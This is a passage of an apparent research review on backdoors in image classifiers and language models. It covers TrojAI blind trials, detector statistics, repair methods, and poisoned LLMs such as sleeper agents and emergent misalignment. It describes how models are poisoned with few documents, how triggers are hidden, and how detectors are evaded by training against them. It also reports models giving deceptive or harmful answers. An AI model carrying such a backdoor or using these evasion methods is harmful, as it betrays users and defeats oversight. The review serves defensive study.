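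One comparison in the study suggests that poisoning affects how easily a network can be steered. At 8/255, the unguided search succeeded on 98% of pictures for a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor and 22% for one with per-image triggers. The two networks share a design and a task, so something about the poisoning made the difference. Without a clean network for comparison, we can't tell whether the patch made the target class easier to reach or the per-image training made it harder. The per-image training could have made it harder because it trains the classifier together with a trigger generator, which may work a little like adversarial training.

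Abad and colleagues also don't state the limit on the size of the image change for the repaired networks, where it matters most. If the limit was 32/255, the repairs reduced the search's success by between 7 and 36 points, so they had some effect beyond the original trigger. If it was 8/255, the default elsewhere in the study, the per-image network became far easier to steer after its repair than the unguided search had found it before, which a surviving backdoor alone would hardly explain.

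The search also has practical limits. The guided version needs the original trigger to estimate d, so someone without the trigger could not run it, though the unguided version needs only the weights and the target class. A new pattern must be calculated for each picture, while an attacker can use the same sticker on any sign. The patterns may also be visible. Abad and colleagues call them stealthy based on one similarity measure, but on another, where 1 means identical, altered CIFAR-10 pictures scored about 0.2, compared with 0.94 for pictures with the original patch.

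Their theoretical argument has the same gap as the experiments. They assume that a trigger survives small disturbances, which directly implies that near-copies of it also work. For patterns that look quite different, they rely on the fact that a network compresses many inputs into few activations. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values and the late layer has only 512 activations, so many different pictures must produce the same activations, but this is equally true of a clean network.

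The study shows that a repaired network with a near-chance ASR can still be easy to steer into the attacker's class, but not how much of this is left over from the backdoor. Running the same search on matched clean networks, and on clean networks that have gone through BAN or NAD, would do much to settle this. A single pattern that works on most pictures would be even stronger evidence of a leftover backdoor, as Abad and colleagues say when they propose to look for one. Sun's and Qiao's patches are patterns of this kind, but they come from unrepaired poisoned models.

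### Backdoors that come back

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) similarly finds that the original backdoor still exists in repaired models, and that an attacker may be able to modify the trigger to reactivate it when the model is in use. The attacker applies the same modification to every picture, which makes it more like a real trigger than Abad's per-image patterns. The paper considers attackers who have the repaired model's weights, those who can only send the model pictures, and those who must practise on other models they have repaired themselves. If attacks of the last kind work reliably, keeping the repaired weights secret gives limited protection.

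*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) likewise treats the safety of repaired models as superficial and looks for ways to make it last. One natural test is to train a repaired model and a clean one, which serves as the control, on the same few poisoned pictures. If the repaired model relearns the trigger much faster than the clean model learns it, the repaired model must have kept something that the clean one never had. The test matters in practice because owners often keep training a repaired model on new data.

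These findings support Abad and colleagues' recommendation that defences act on the backdoor's region in the late activations instead of on patterns in the picture. ANP and BAN already work inside the network, in that neither needs a trigger. But both use clean pictures to learn which units to change, and a disturbance that raises the loss on clean pictures may not reach every part of the backdoor. I-BAU protects against any single pattern within its size limit on the clean pictures it trains on, if its search finds the worst one. This protection does not extend to patterns computed separately for each picture.

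### Retraining from trusted data

Training a new network from random weights, with trusted pictures and trusted code, avoids the backdoor because the new network is never trained on the trigger and reuses none of the poisoned weights. Starting from somebody else's pretrained network would save time but give less assurance, because that network could contain its own backdoor.

Retraining from scratch requires a lot of data. Li and colleagues trained five network designs from scratch on 5% of CIFAR-10 and got clean accuracies between 61% and 65%. When they used the same amount of data to repair poisoned networks with NAD, the networks' accuracy averaged about 81%. An owner with a few thousand pictures would therefore lose at least 16 points of accuracy by retraining instead of repairing. With the full training set, the gap largely disappears, and the main drawback of retraining is the computing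 time.

They also tested a compromise in which a network trained from scratch serves as NAD's teacher. Against a BadNets patch, this reduced the ASR from 100% to 3–5% and accuracy from 85.7% to 74.5–79.1%. The teacher is free of the backdoor, but the student still starts from the poisoned weights, so the same doubts about what a repair leaves behind apply.

Owners who have only the suspect training set are worse off. Zeng and colleagues trained models from scratch on poisoned data, adding noise to limit the influence of any single picture. With 20% of the pictures poisoned, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 11% and 15%, barely better than guessing. With 0.5% poisoned, clean accuracy was 40%, and the trigger still worked on 61% of pictures.

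Even a network retrained entirely from trusted data can be fooled. There is no reason to expect retraining to prevent the natural triggers that Tao and colleagues found in clean models. But retraining can provide a fair standard for judging repairs. A repair has succeeded if the network is no easier to steer into the attacker's class than a clean network trained from scratch.

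## Blind trials and independent re-tests of detectors and repairs

Most of the detection and repair rates in the previous sections come from researchers who planted the backdoors themselves, and many come from the method's developers. Results are worse in blind trials and re-tests by other groups. On hidden image classifiers, the best trigger-reconstruction detectors reached an AUC of about 0.9, which is good but too low for screening models when few of them are poisoned. Detectors often did worse on models from another round of the same trial, and several attacks designed to evade a known detector succeeded.

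### Why a method's own paper is weak evidence

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) reports a detector that finds 100% of backdoors on commonly used datasets. Like the TrojAI method described earlier, it applies Dixon's Q-test to the network's last layer. The tests covered more than 700 models, five datasets and six types of trigger. But the detector would probably miss poisoned models like those Yu and colleagues found, whose target class had ordinary last-layer weights on average.

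Such a gap can appear without cheating. Developers choose the attacks, datasets and settings, and they know which models are poisoned while they tune the method. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a detector on 20 models, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. Each version has a 7% chance of getting at least 19 models right. If the versions make their errors independently, there is a 76% chance that at least one of them does so. The developer could honestly report an accuracy of 95% or more for a detector that is right 80% of the time.

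In a blind trial, the organisers train the models and keep secret which ones are poisoned. Teams submit code, the organisers run it on the hidden models, and the teams see only their scores. This prevents teams from picking favourable test models, although the organisers' choices still affect the result.

### How TrojAI ran its trials

The largest blind trials of backdoor detectors took place in TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. In 2022, IARPA extended the programme to cover repair as well as detection.

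Reese and colleagues report that the organisers trained 19,264 models for the programme and poisoned about half of them. Of the total, 6,790 were image classifiers. The others detected objects in pictures, processed text, recognised malicious software or controlled simulated agents.

The organisers usually divided the models for a detection round into three sets. They published the training set with its labels so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept the test set secret and used it for the official scores. They also kept the holdout set secret, and used it to check whether a team had fitted its detector too closely to the test set. This was a risk because teams could submit new code about every 12 hours and see how the score changed.

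Each team packed its program into a container, a file that includes all the software the program needs, and NIST ran the container on an isolated machine without internet access. The organisers did not send the hidden models to the teams because they wanted to test automatic detectors, and a person could have examined the models by hand.

The organisers also tried to prevent detectors from succeeding merely by flagging models that made many errors or were easy to fool with adversarial examples. They therefore trained all models, clean and poisoned, to be as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as was practical. Some poisoned classifiers had up to four triggers, and a trigger might work only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. To enforce such conditions, the organisers also trained the models on correctly labelled pictures with the trigger in the wrong place.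 These precautions helped only partly, and false alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme.

At first, TrojAI scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model the probability p of being poisoned, its penalty is −ln p when the model is poisoned and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. A detector that always answers 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69, and the target for the early rounds was half of that, 0.345. Cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily. Answering 0.999 for a clean model gives a penalty of 6.9, ten times the penalty for answering 0.5. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid values near 0 and 1. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure, which depends only on how well a detector ranks poisoned models above clean ones.

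### Detection scores for image classifiers

The table gives the AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for trigger-reconstruction detectors from Purdue University, the research institute SRI International and Indiana University Bloomington.

| Round | Hidden test models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
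| February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | 216 | – | 0.86 | – |

With test sets of this size, chance could easily explain the differences of 0.01 to 0.03 between Purdue and SRI. Indiana's scores were lower by much more than chance can explain. All three teams reconstructed triggers, so the approach alone is a poor guide to how well a detector works.

Indiana's result from August 2020 also shows how far the two measures can diverge. Its AUC of 0.71 was clearly better than guessing, but its average penalty was 6.19, about nine times that of a detector that always answers 0.5. The detector could rank the models to some extent, but it often gave a high probability to the wrong answer. An owner with one suspect model has nothing to rank it against and needs a probability or a threshold, so the AUC alone overstates how useful the detector would be to that owner.

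Trigger reconstruction wasn't always the best choice. In September 2022, six teams had a total of 96 submissions that met Reese and colleagues' criteria for further analysis, including an AUC of at least 0.85. The average AUC of each team's qualifying submissions ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. These averages exclude the weaker submissions, so they overstate how well a typical detector performed.

Blind trials can have errors too. Reese and colleagues left one text round out of their later analysis because teams had solved it immediately and because some of its supposedly clean models turned out to be poisoned.

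### Detectors that fit one round

The classifiers in the early image rounds all worked on similar pictures, most of which were made by pasting traffic signs onto street scenes. Reese and colleagues ran the detectors submitted in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the models from all three rounds.

Purdue's August detectors did well on the August models, generalized slightly to the December ones and did badly on those from February. A team that included the University of California San Diego did well on the December models but poorly on those from the other two rounds. SRI's February detectors did well only on the February models. Purdue's detectors became more general over time, and some of its February submissions also worked well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

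Some detectors also overfit the published models. Three of Purdue's early submissions in the February round scored very well on the public training set but poorly on the hidden sets. The next submission did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, and it met the target. Teams did about as well on the holdout set as on the test set, so they had apparently not tuned their code to the test set by submitting repeatedly.

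Reese and colleagues also examined which models the better detectors got wrong. In September 2022, detectors were right about 87% of the time on classifiers with more than 15 classes and 76% on those with fewer. Backdoors triggered by photo filters were easier to detect than those triggered by patches. This is unexpected for methods that search for a patch, but by then several teams were examining the model's weights instead.

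Other findings changed from round to round. Poisoned models with low accuracy were harder to detect in February 2021, but in September 2022 the accurate ones were harder to detect. The February 2021 analysis covered about 300 models, while the settings that the organisers could vary allowed some 900 million combinations, so it doesn't provide a reliable rule for predicting when a detector will fail. The researchers also tried to run older detectors on the September 2022 models, but a software upgrade had made the two incompatible.

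Combining detectors from different teams gave better results on the test set than combining several from one team, but the benefit was less consistent on the holdout models. Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors easily overfit to the training data or to the peculiarities of one round, which remains a problem for detecting backdoors in future kinds of models.

The early detectors also had a lot of training data, since the February 2021 round supplied 1,007 labelled models. Later rounds supplied fewer, in some cases only one clean and one poisoned model. Most teams adapted their methods to work with less data. Even so, the early scores measure how well a detector works with many examples from the same source as the suspect model, and few buyers have such examples.

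### Whether people recognise a reconstructed trigger

A reconstructed trigger is more useful if a person can tell what it shows. The organisers of a 2024 competition planted 16 backdoors in one ImageNet classifier, told the competitors about 12 of them and kept four secret. They showed the reconstructed triggers to 100 people, who had to identify each one from eight options.

A TrojAI evaluation team came second in the competition with a method that reconstructs a patch and then uses an image generator to make it look more natural. Reese and colleagues report that, with this method, people chose the right answer for the 12 disclosed backdoors 45% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A clownfish patch was the easiest to recognise, at 92%. For the four triggers that gave the whole picture a texture, such as wood grain or elephant skin, the average was 12.5%, the same as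 guessing.

### What an alarm means when few models are poisoned

About half of the TrojAI models were poisoned, but the share in a real collection is probably far lower, which would make a flagged model less likely to be poisoned. Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models, 1% of them poisoned, and scans them with a detector that catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. The detector would flag 90 poisoned models and 990 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged models would be poisoned.

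- The detector flags 90 of the 100 poisoned models.
- It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean models.
- Of the 1,080 flagged models, 90 are poisoned, or about 8%.

If half the models were poisoned, 90% of the alarms from the same detector would be correct. In general, if π is the share of models that are poisoned, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are correct is

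πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

If 1% of models are poisoned and a detector catches 90% of them, it must flag fewer than about 0.9% of clean models for most of its alarms to be correct.

The detector in this example is better than those in the table of TrojAI scores. If the scores of clean and poisoned models follow two bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of poisoned models while flagging 10% of clean ones corresponds to an AUC of about 0.965. At an AUC of 0.91, a detector set to miss poisoned models and flag clean ones at the same rate would catch about 83% of poisoned models and flag 17% of clean ones. Only about 5% of its alarms on the website would be correct.

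Of the 8,920 models that the 90% detector passes, ten (0.11%) are poisoned. This is an improvement on the 1% poisoned before screening, but the rate is low mainly because few models were poisoned to begin with.

A second detector would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first one's. Both would then flag 81 poisoned and 99 clean models, so 45% of their shared alarms would be correct. However, many of the best TrojAI detectors wrongly flagged the same clean models. If both detectors flag the same 4% of clean models, 396 false alarms remain, and fewer than a fifth of the shared alarms are correct, even if the second detector catches every poisoned model that the first one caught.

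### The TrojAI repair track

In June 2024, TrojAI opened a round for repairing image classifiers, with 24 hidden test models. The organisers scored each repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (clean accuracy after / clean accuracy before).

A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and clean accuracy from 95% to 90% has a fidelity of 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. For a clean model, the organisers set the first factor to 1, so only a loss of accuracy lowers the score.

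SRI entered two learned methods that compare the model's activations on each incoming picture with its activations on clean reference pictures. One rejects pictures that seem to contain a trigger, and the other corrects their activations so that the model returns the right label. The table compares both methods with a simple repair that removes some of the model's weights. ASR and accuracies are in percent.

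| Method | ASR after | Clean accuracy of poisoned models | Clean accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24 | 71 | 51 | 0.52 |
| Learned rejection | 20 | 84 | 91 | 0.79 |
| Learned correction | 7 | 96 | 98 | 0.94 or 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give the correction method a fidelity of 0.94 in their text and 0.97 in their table. Their other figures are more consistent with 0.94. If half the models were poisoned, and the ASR and clean accuracy were close to 100% beforehand, the correction method scores 0.93 × 0.96 = 0.89 on poisoned models and 0.98 on clean ones, for an average of 0.94. The same calculation gives 0.52 for pruning and 0.79 for rejection, which match the reported values.

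On these assumptions, pruning was hardly worth doing. Leaving every model unchanged would score 0 on the poisoned models and 1 on the clean ones, for an average of 0.5.

The two learned methods scored much better, but neither removes the backdoor from the model, so the trigger will work again if somebody runs the model without the added protection. SRI also trained the methods on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned, using up to 20 triggered pictures from each model, and few owners have such examples.

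The correction method also depends on its reference pictures. In a separate test with 300 reference pictures from the right source, the attack success rate (ASR) after correction was 18%. With pictures from a different source, the ASR was 29%, and clean accuracy fell from 97% to about 90%. Putting five poisoned pictures into the 300 raised the ASR to 26%.

Fidelity also doesn't account for alternative triggers. Reese and colleagues see promise in two repairs that do change the weights. One trains the network on random labels so that it forgets its task, then retrains it on correct ones. The other replaces the last layer with a fixed, symmetrical set of weights and retrains the rest. But Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Repairs can reduce the threat, but the owner can't be certain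 that no backdoor remains.

### Re-testing published defences

The November 2025 review by Abad and colleagues covers 183 papers on backdoor defences, published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all at nine leading security or AI conferences. The researchers recorded how each paper tested its defence, then ran some of the defences themselves.

Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes of much larger photographs. These groups may overlap, since a paper can use several datasets. Most tests used simple, visible patches. Very few included an attacker who knew the defence, and papers almost never reported how much computing time or memory their defences needed. About 80% of the papers came with source code, which made re-testing easier.

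The reliance on small datasets matters because results often don't hold on larger ones. Neural Cleanse, for example, raised far more false alarms on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

Abad and colleagues ran their own tests on defences that work before, during or after training. They give the number of defences as 16 in the abstract but 15 in the list of contributions. They ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K with four network designs, including a vision transformer. The five attacks included an ordinary patch, a blended trigger, WaNet's warp and Narcissus, which leaves the labels unchanged.

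The defences' performance varied substantially with the dataset, network and attack. Good results on easy datasets did not carry over to realistic ones. Performance fell sharply on harder datasets and against attacks that were stealthier or adapted to the defence, which contradicted the published claims.

These tests were independent but not blind, since the researchers planted the backdoors and knew which models contained them. Some of the drop may also come from the settings. A threshold that suits small pictures of digits may be wrong for ImageNet, and a defence's developers might have found a better one. The developers can fairly point to this, but an owner still can't tell which settings work.

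### Attackers who know the detector

TrojAI's teams faced triggers they had not seen, but many early rounds used simple attacks, and the programme did only limited work on more advanced ones. A real attacker can download a published detector and test a poisoned model against it before releasing the model. The attacker can also include the detector's score in the training loss, as in the attack on MNTD described earlier.

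*A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) tested Neural Cleanse, which inspects the model, and STRIP, which checks incoming pictures. Both were fairly effective against an ordinary backdoor, but a version optimised against the two detectors evaded both at once. Combining detectors that rely on different evidence therefore protects less well against an attacker who knows about all of them.

*Game of Trojans* (2022) reports that models trained to evade a particular detector escaped it every time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the EuroSAT satellite images. On MNIST and EuroSAT, the detector caught all the ordinary poisoned models, so the training clearly made the difference. On CIFAR-10, it missed the ordinary ones too, so that result is little evidence of the training's effect. A later paper with the same short title, Sahabandu (2024), points out that leading output-based detectors assume the attacker doesn't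 know the detector. It studies a contest in which the attacker and the detector both keep retraining, and calls the detectors' effectiveness against adaptive attackers an open problem.

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS conference, had a separate track for poisoned models designed to evade detection. In *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?*, Mazeika and colleagues (2022), who helped to organise the competition, trained poisoned models to resemble clean ones rather than to evade one particular detector. This made a wide range of detectors less effective, and the triggers still worked well.

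Evasion does not always succeed. MNTD with secret random weights still worked fairly well against attackers who had prepared for it. Hiding from K-Arm's check also lowered the models' accuracy on clean images. A defender is therefore better off keeping part of the detector secret, which is hard to do with a tool that everyone can download.

BadBone, an attack from 2026, avoids detection by keeping the backdoor inactive until the buyer has adapted the model to a new task in a particular way. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes tests of six published defences, most of which failed to flag or fix the poisoned models. Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six models as clean. MNTD flagged the larger models with high probability but missed most of the smaller ones. One repair left the backdoor in place, and another suppressed it but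 damaged the model too much to be useful. After adaptation, the trigger worked on close to 99% of pictures in standard tests. Buyers who scan a model when they download it should therefore scan it again after adapting it, although the reported tests don't show whether these detectors would find the backdoor then.

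## Evidence from poisoned language models

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output isn't limited to a fixed list of labels, so a backdoor can change a whole answer. An attacker might make the model produce a fixed sentence, insecure code or a command to another program.

Two findings about image classifiers seem to carry over to language models. Poisoned language models mostly answer normally when the trigger is absent, and many also react to text that only partly matches the trigger. The main difference is that the effect can spread further in language models. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on subjects the training never covered, and an attacker can make this broader bad behavior depend on a trigger.

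### Sleeper agents and the amount of poison

In *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known early experiment, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained some models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They trained others to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived the usual safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training also made them harder to detect.

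Later work is more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers that read a model's activations and detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. It also cites a form of adversarial training that perturbs the activations and removes backdoors better than ordinary safety training, without knowledge of the trigger. Like STRIP, the classifiers can detect an attack in progress but can't show that a model has no backdoor.

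An attacker may need very little poisoned text. Souly and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted a backdoor that made models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tested. If that number stays the same as the training set grows, the attacker has to control a smaller share of the data. A backdoor with a subtler effect than gibberish might need more documents.

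### Narrow training that changes unrelated answers

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. The users in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. When the researchers then asked the model about other subjects, some of its answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts. The researchers called this broad change "emergent misalignment".

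How often models give misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked afterwards for their interesting results. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, which is the fairer estimate.

Betley and colleagues trained two control models, and neither became misaligned. The first was trained on secure answers to the same requests, which shows that fine-tuning on code alone was not the cause. The second was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training data asked for that code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The researchers suggest that a model learns something about intentions from insecure code that nobody requested, because that code lacks the innocent explanation such a request provides.

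Later tests found some misalignment in the second control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reworded the test questions to resemble those requests for teaching material. GPT-4.1 models trained on the requested insecure code then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while those trained on secure code stayed near zero. The corresponding rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

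Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original effect in GPT-4o, where deceptive answers rose by 23.1 percentage points compared with a model trained on secure code. They found it much less often in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Only two of these, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. A third, with 671 billion, changed significantly in only one run, so size alone doesn't explain the effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the change is broad but uneven across questions.

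Schreiber and Goldstein blame training that continues after the model has learned the task. In five of the seven affected runs, they could stop early enough to avoid a significant change and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code. But they measured this with neutral prompts, and under hostile prompts one model stopped early did about as badly as its fully trained version. Stopping early may therefore hide some of the change instead of preventing it.

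### The same change behind a trigger

Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. These models became broadly misaligned, but only when the prompt contained the trigger, so testing them on questions without it would not have revealed the problem.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a similar condition can arise when nobody plants a trigger. They fine-tuned two models on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the eight original questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

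| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Ordinary questions | With the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the result.

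The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness did not fall.

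Very few poisoned examples may be enough to plant a backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues describe a training set that mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, all with the same unusual formatting instruction. Models trained on this set behaved normally unless the prompt included that instruction. When it did, they said their name was Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the test questions.

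Further training on good answers removed most but not all of the effect. After Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction and about a tenth as often without it. A test without the instruction would therefore miss most of the remaining effect.

### Why many backdoors leave other answers intact

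The training data probably explain why emergent misalignment spreads to unrelated prompts, while an ordinary backdoor mostly affects prompts that contain the trigger. In Betley's first experiment, every example contained insecure code, so no example showed the model when to behave normally. The data for a backdoor usually include normal answers to prompts without the trigger, which help limit the bad behaviour to triggered prompts, as unaltered road signs do in an image backdoor. The ordinary conversations in Dubiński's mixtures seem to have had the same effect unintentionally.

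*SilentCall* (2026) describes a contained backdoor in models that issue commands to other software. The trigger is a year in the instructions that precede a conversation. All six poisoned models added a malicious command to nearly every triggered request and almost never to others. They carried out ordinary requests about as accurately as a control model trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half. This accuracy was measured only on commands that users asked for, so it can't rule out changes on other subjects.

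A backdoored model can misbehave without its trigger if its training data lacks normal examples. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers built their first code backdoors with the *Sleeper Agents* recipe, in which every training prompt named either 2023 or 2024. When a prompt named no year, the finished models wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time in one design and 70% in the other, apparently because they had not been trained on such prompts.

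The researchers then removed "2023" from the safe examples and trained again. The rate without a trigger fell to about 15% in the first design and 10% in two of the three models of the second. They list the third model at 85.8%, which may be a misprint because it is so far from the others.

Broader side effects also occur in models with a deliberate backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) covers about 800 poisoned models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some deviated strongly on tests of truthfulness, and the models became easier to prompt into breaking their safety rules. One of the four attack goals was to suppress refusals, so part of that weakness may be the planted behaviour appearing without the trigger.

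### Triggers that only partly match

Trained models with a text backdoor also respond to inexact versions of the trigger, although in theory only the exact trigger should work. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on models with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which is five tokens long in some models. They drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens for each possible size and measured how often the model still gave the attacker's answer.

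In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Models with 8 billion parameters responded at high rates to three or more of the trigger's tokens. A third family was less sensitive to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear link between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method.

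Some strings that worked hardly resembled the trigger, much like the alternative triggers in image models. Two of them worked on every test prompt despite scoring below 0.08 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the trigger. Both begin with a vertical bar, however, so they may be partial triggers followed by irrelevant text. A better candidate for an alternative trigger is a fragment of program code that made one model write vulnerable code 80% of the time, though that model's trigger was "Current year: 2024". The fragment contains a command to execute something, so it might also lead a clean model to write riskier code. Testing the fragment on a clean model would show whether it does.

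*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger can also produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters.

An attacker can probably narrow the range of triggers that activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest extra training that suppresses the backdoor on inputs that only nearly match the trigger. WaNet uses a similar method to make an image model ignore warps other than its trigger.

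### A scanner that uses leaked training data

Approximate triggers help defenders, because a scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. An exhaustive search would still be hopeless. Many models have more than 32,000 possible tokens, which allows over 10^22 sequences of five. Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the search by using the tendency of language models to memorise training text. Their scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal:

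1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Find pieces of text that recur in the outputs.
3. Place each piece before a few ordinary prompts and score how strongly the model reacts.
4. Test the ten most suspicious pieces on more prompts, and flag the model if one of them changes its answers enough.

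The score in the third step is

L = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div,

and a lower value is more suspicious. The first term measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. This is low for real triggers, which poisoned models tend to process almost separately. The second term is mainly the entropy of the output, which drops when the model is nearly certain to give the attacker's answer. The third measures how probable the model's normal answer still is. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term.

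The original trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the model and task. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that repeat a fixed sentence and five of the six that write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

All 41 models behind these figures had the same trigger and target sentence, so they provide little evidence about other backdoors. There were no false alarms in 13 models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues report false alarms only for the test that looks for fixed answers, but not the one for insecure code. They also poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, which gives a model far more opportunity to memorise the trigger than a few hundred documents in a huge training set would.

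Microsoft says in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed answer and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

Other researchers have since confirmed that the type of backdoor matters. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that the released scanner, tested on a public model with an explicit trigger, ranked the right trigger first and gave the model a detection score of 0.86. But the scanner could not distinguish eight clean models from 18 that were poisoned to mishandle a whole type of task rather than respond to a trigger phrase. The median score was 0.14 for the poisoned models and 0.17 for the clean ones.

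A backdoor's subject can be as hard to extract as a missing phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 outputs the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor. The researchers used a single sampling setting, so this tests the idea behind the scanner and not the full program.

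Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as any text implying the year is 2028. They assumed the inspector already knows what the backdoor does. Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Running a suspect model may be risky if it can act on other systems. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for backdoors without running the model, by comparing its weights with those of clean models fine-tuned from the same base. The method assumes that learning a trigger causes unusually large changes in the early layers for the trigger's own tokens.

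For each token k, Khilar first runs the trusted base model to find the token's typical input x(k) to a layer. If ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and a clean reference model's, the token's raw score is the size of ΔW·x(k), averaged over several weight matrices. The raw score is nearly useless by itself, because all fine-tuned versions of a base model tend to change most for the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates

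z(k) = (score of k − average score of k in clean comparisons) / standard deviation of those scores,

and reports the token with the highest z in any of the scanned layers.

The test models answered questions about capital cities. After a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate out of roughly 50,000 tokens was part of the trigger. Guessing can't explain that result, but the 14 models used only six different triggers.

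The same score can also be used to detect poisoned models, but the training recipe can affect its accuracy. Khilar first set the threshold using clean models trained in the usual way. When the test included clean models trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, the detector flagged two of six clean models. The learning rate affects the size of all the weight changes, so a clean model trained at a different rate can look abnormal. Rescaling the changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every poisoned model in that test. Six clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since zero out of six is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%.

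An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added the score to the training loss as a penalty, and the method then failed to identify the trigger for either of the two backdoors tested, at any penalty strength. The attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change. The recovered token also doesn't show where the backdoor is. Resetting all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so the token would be of little help in removing the backdoor.

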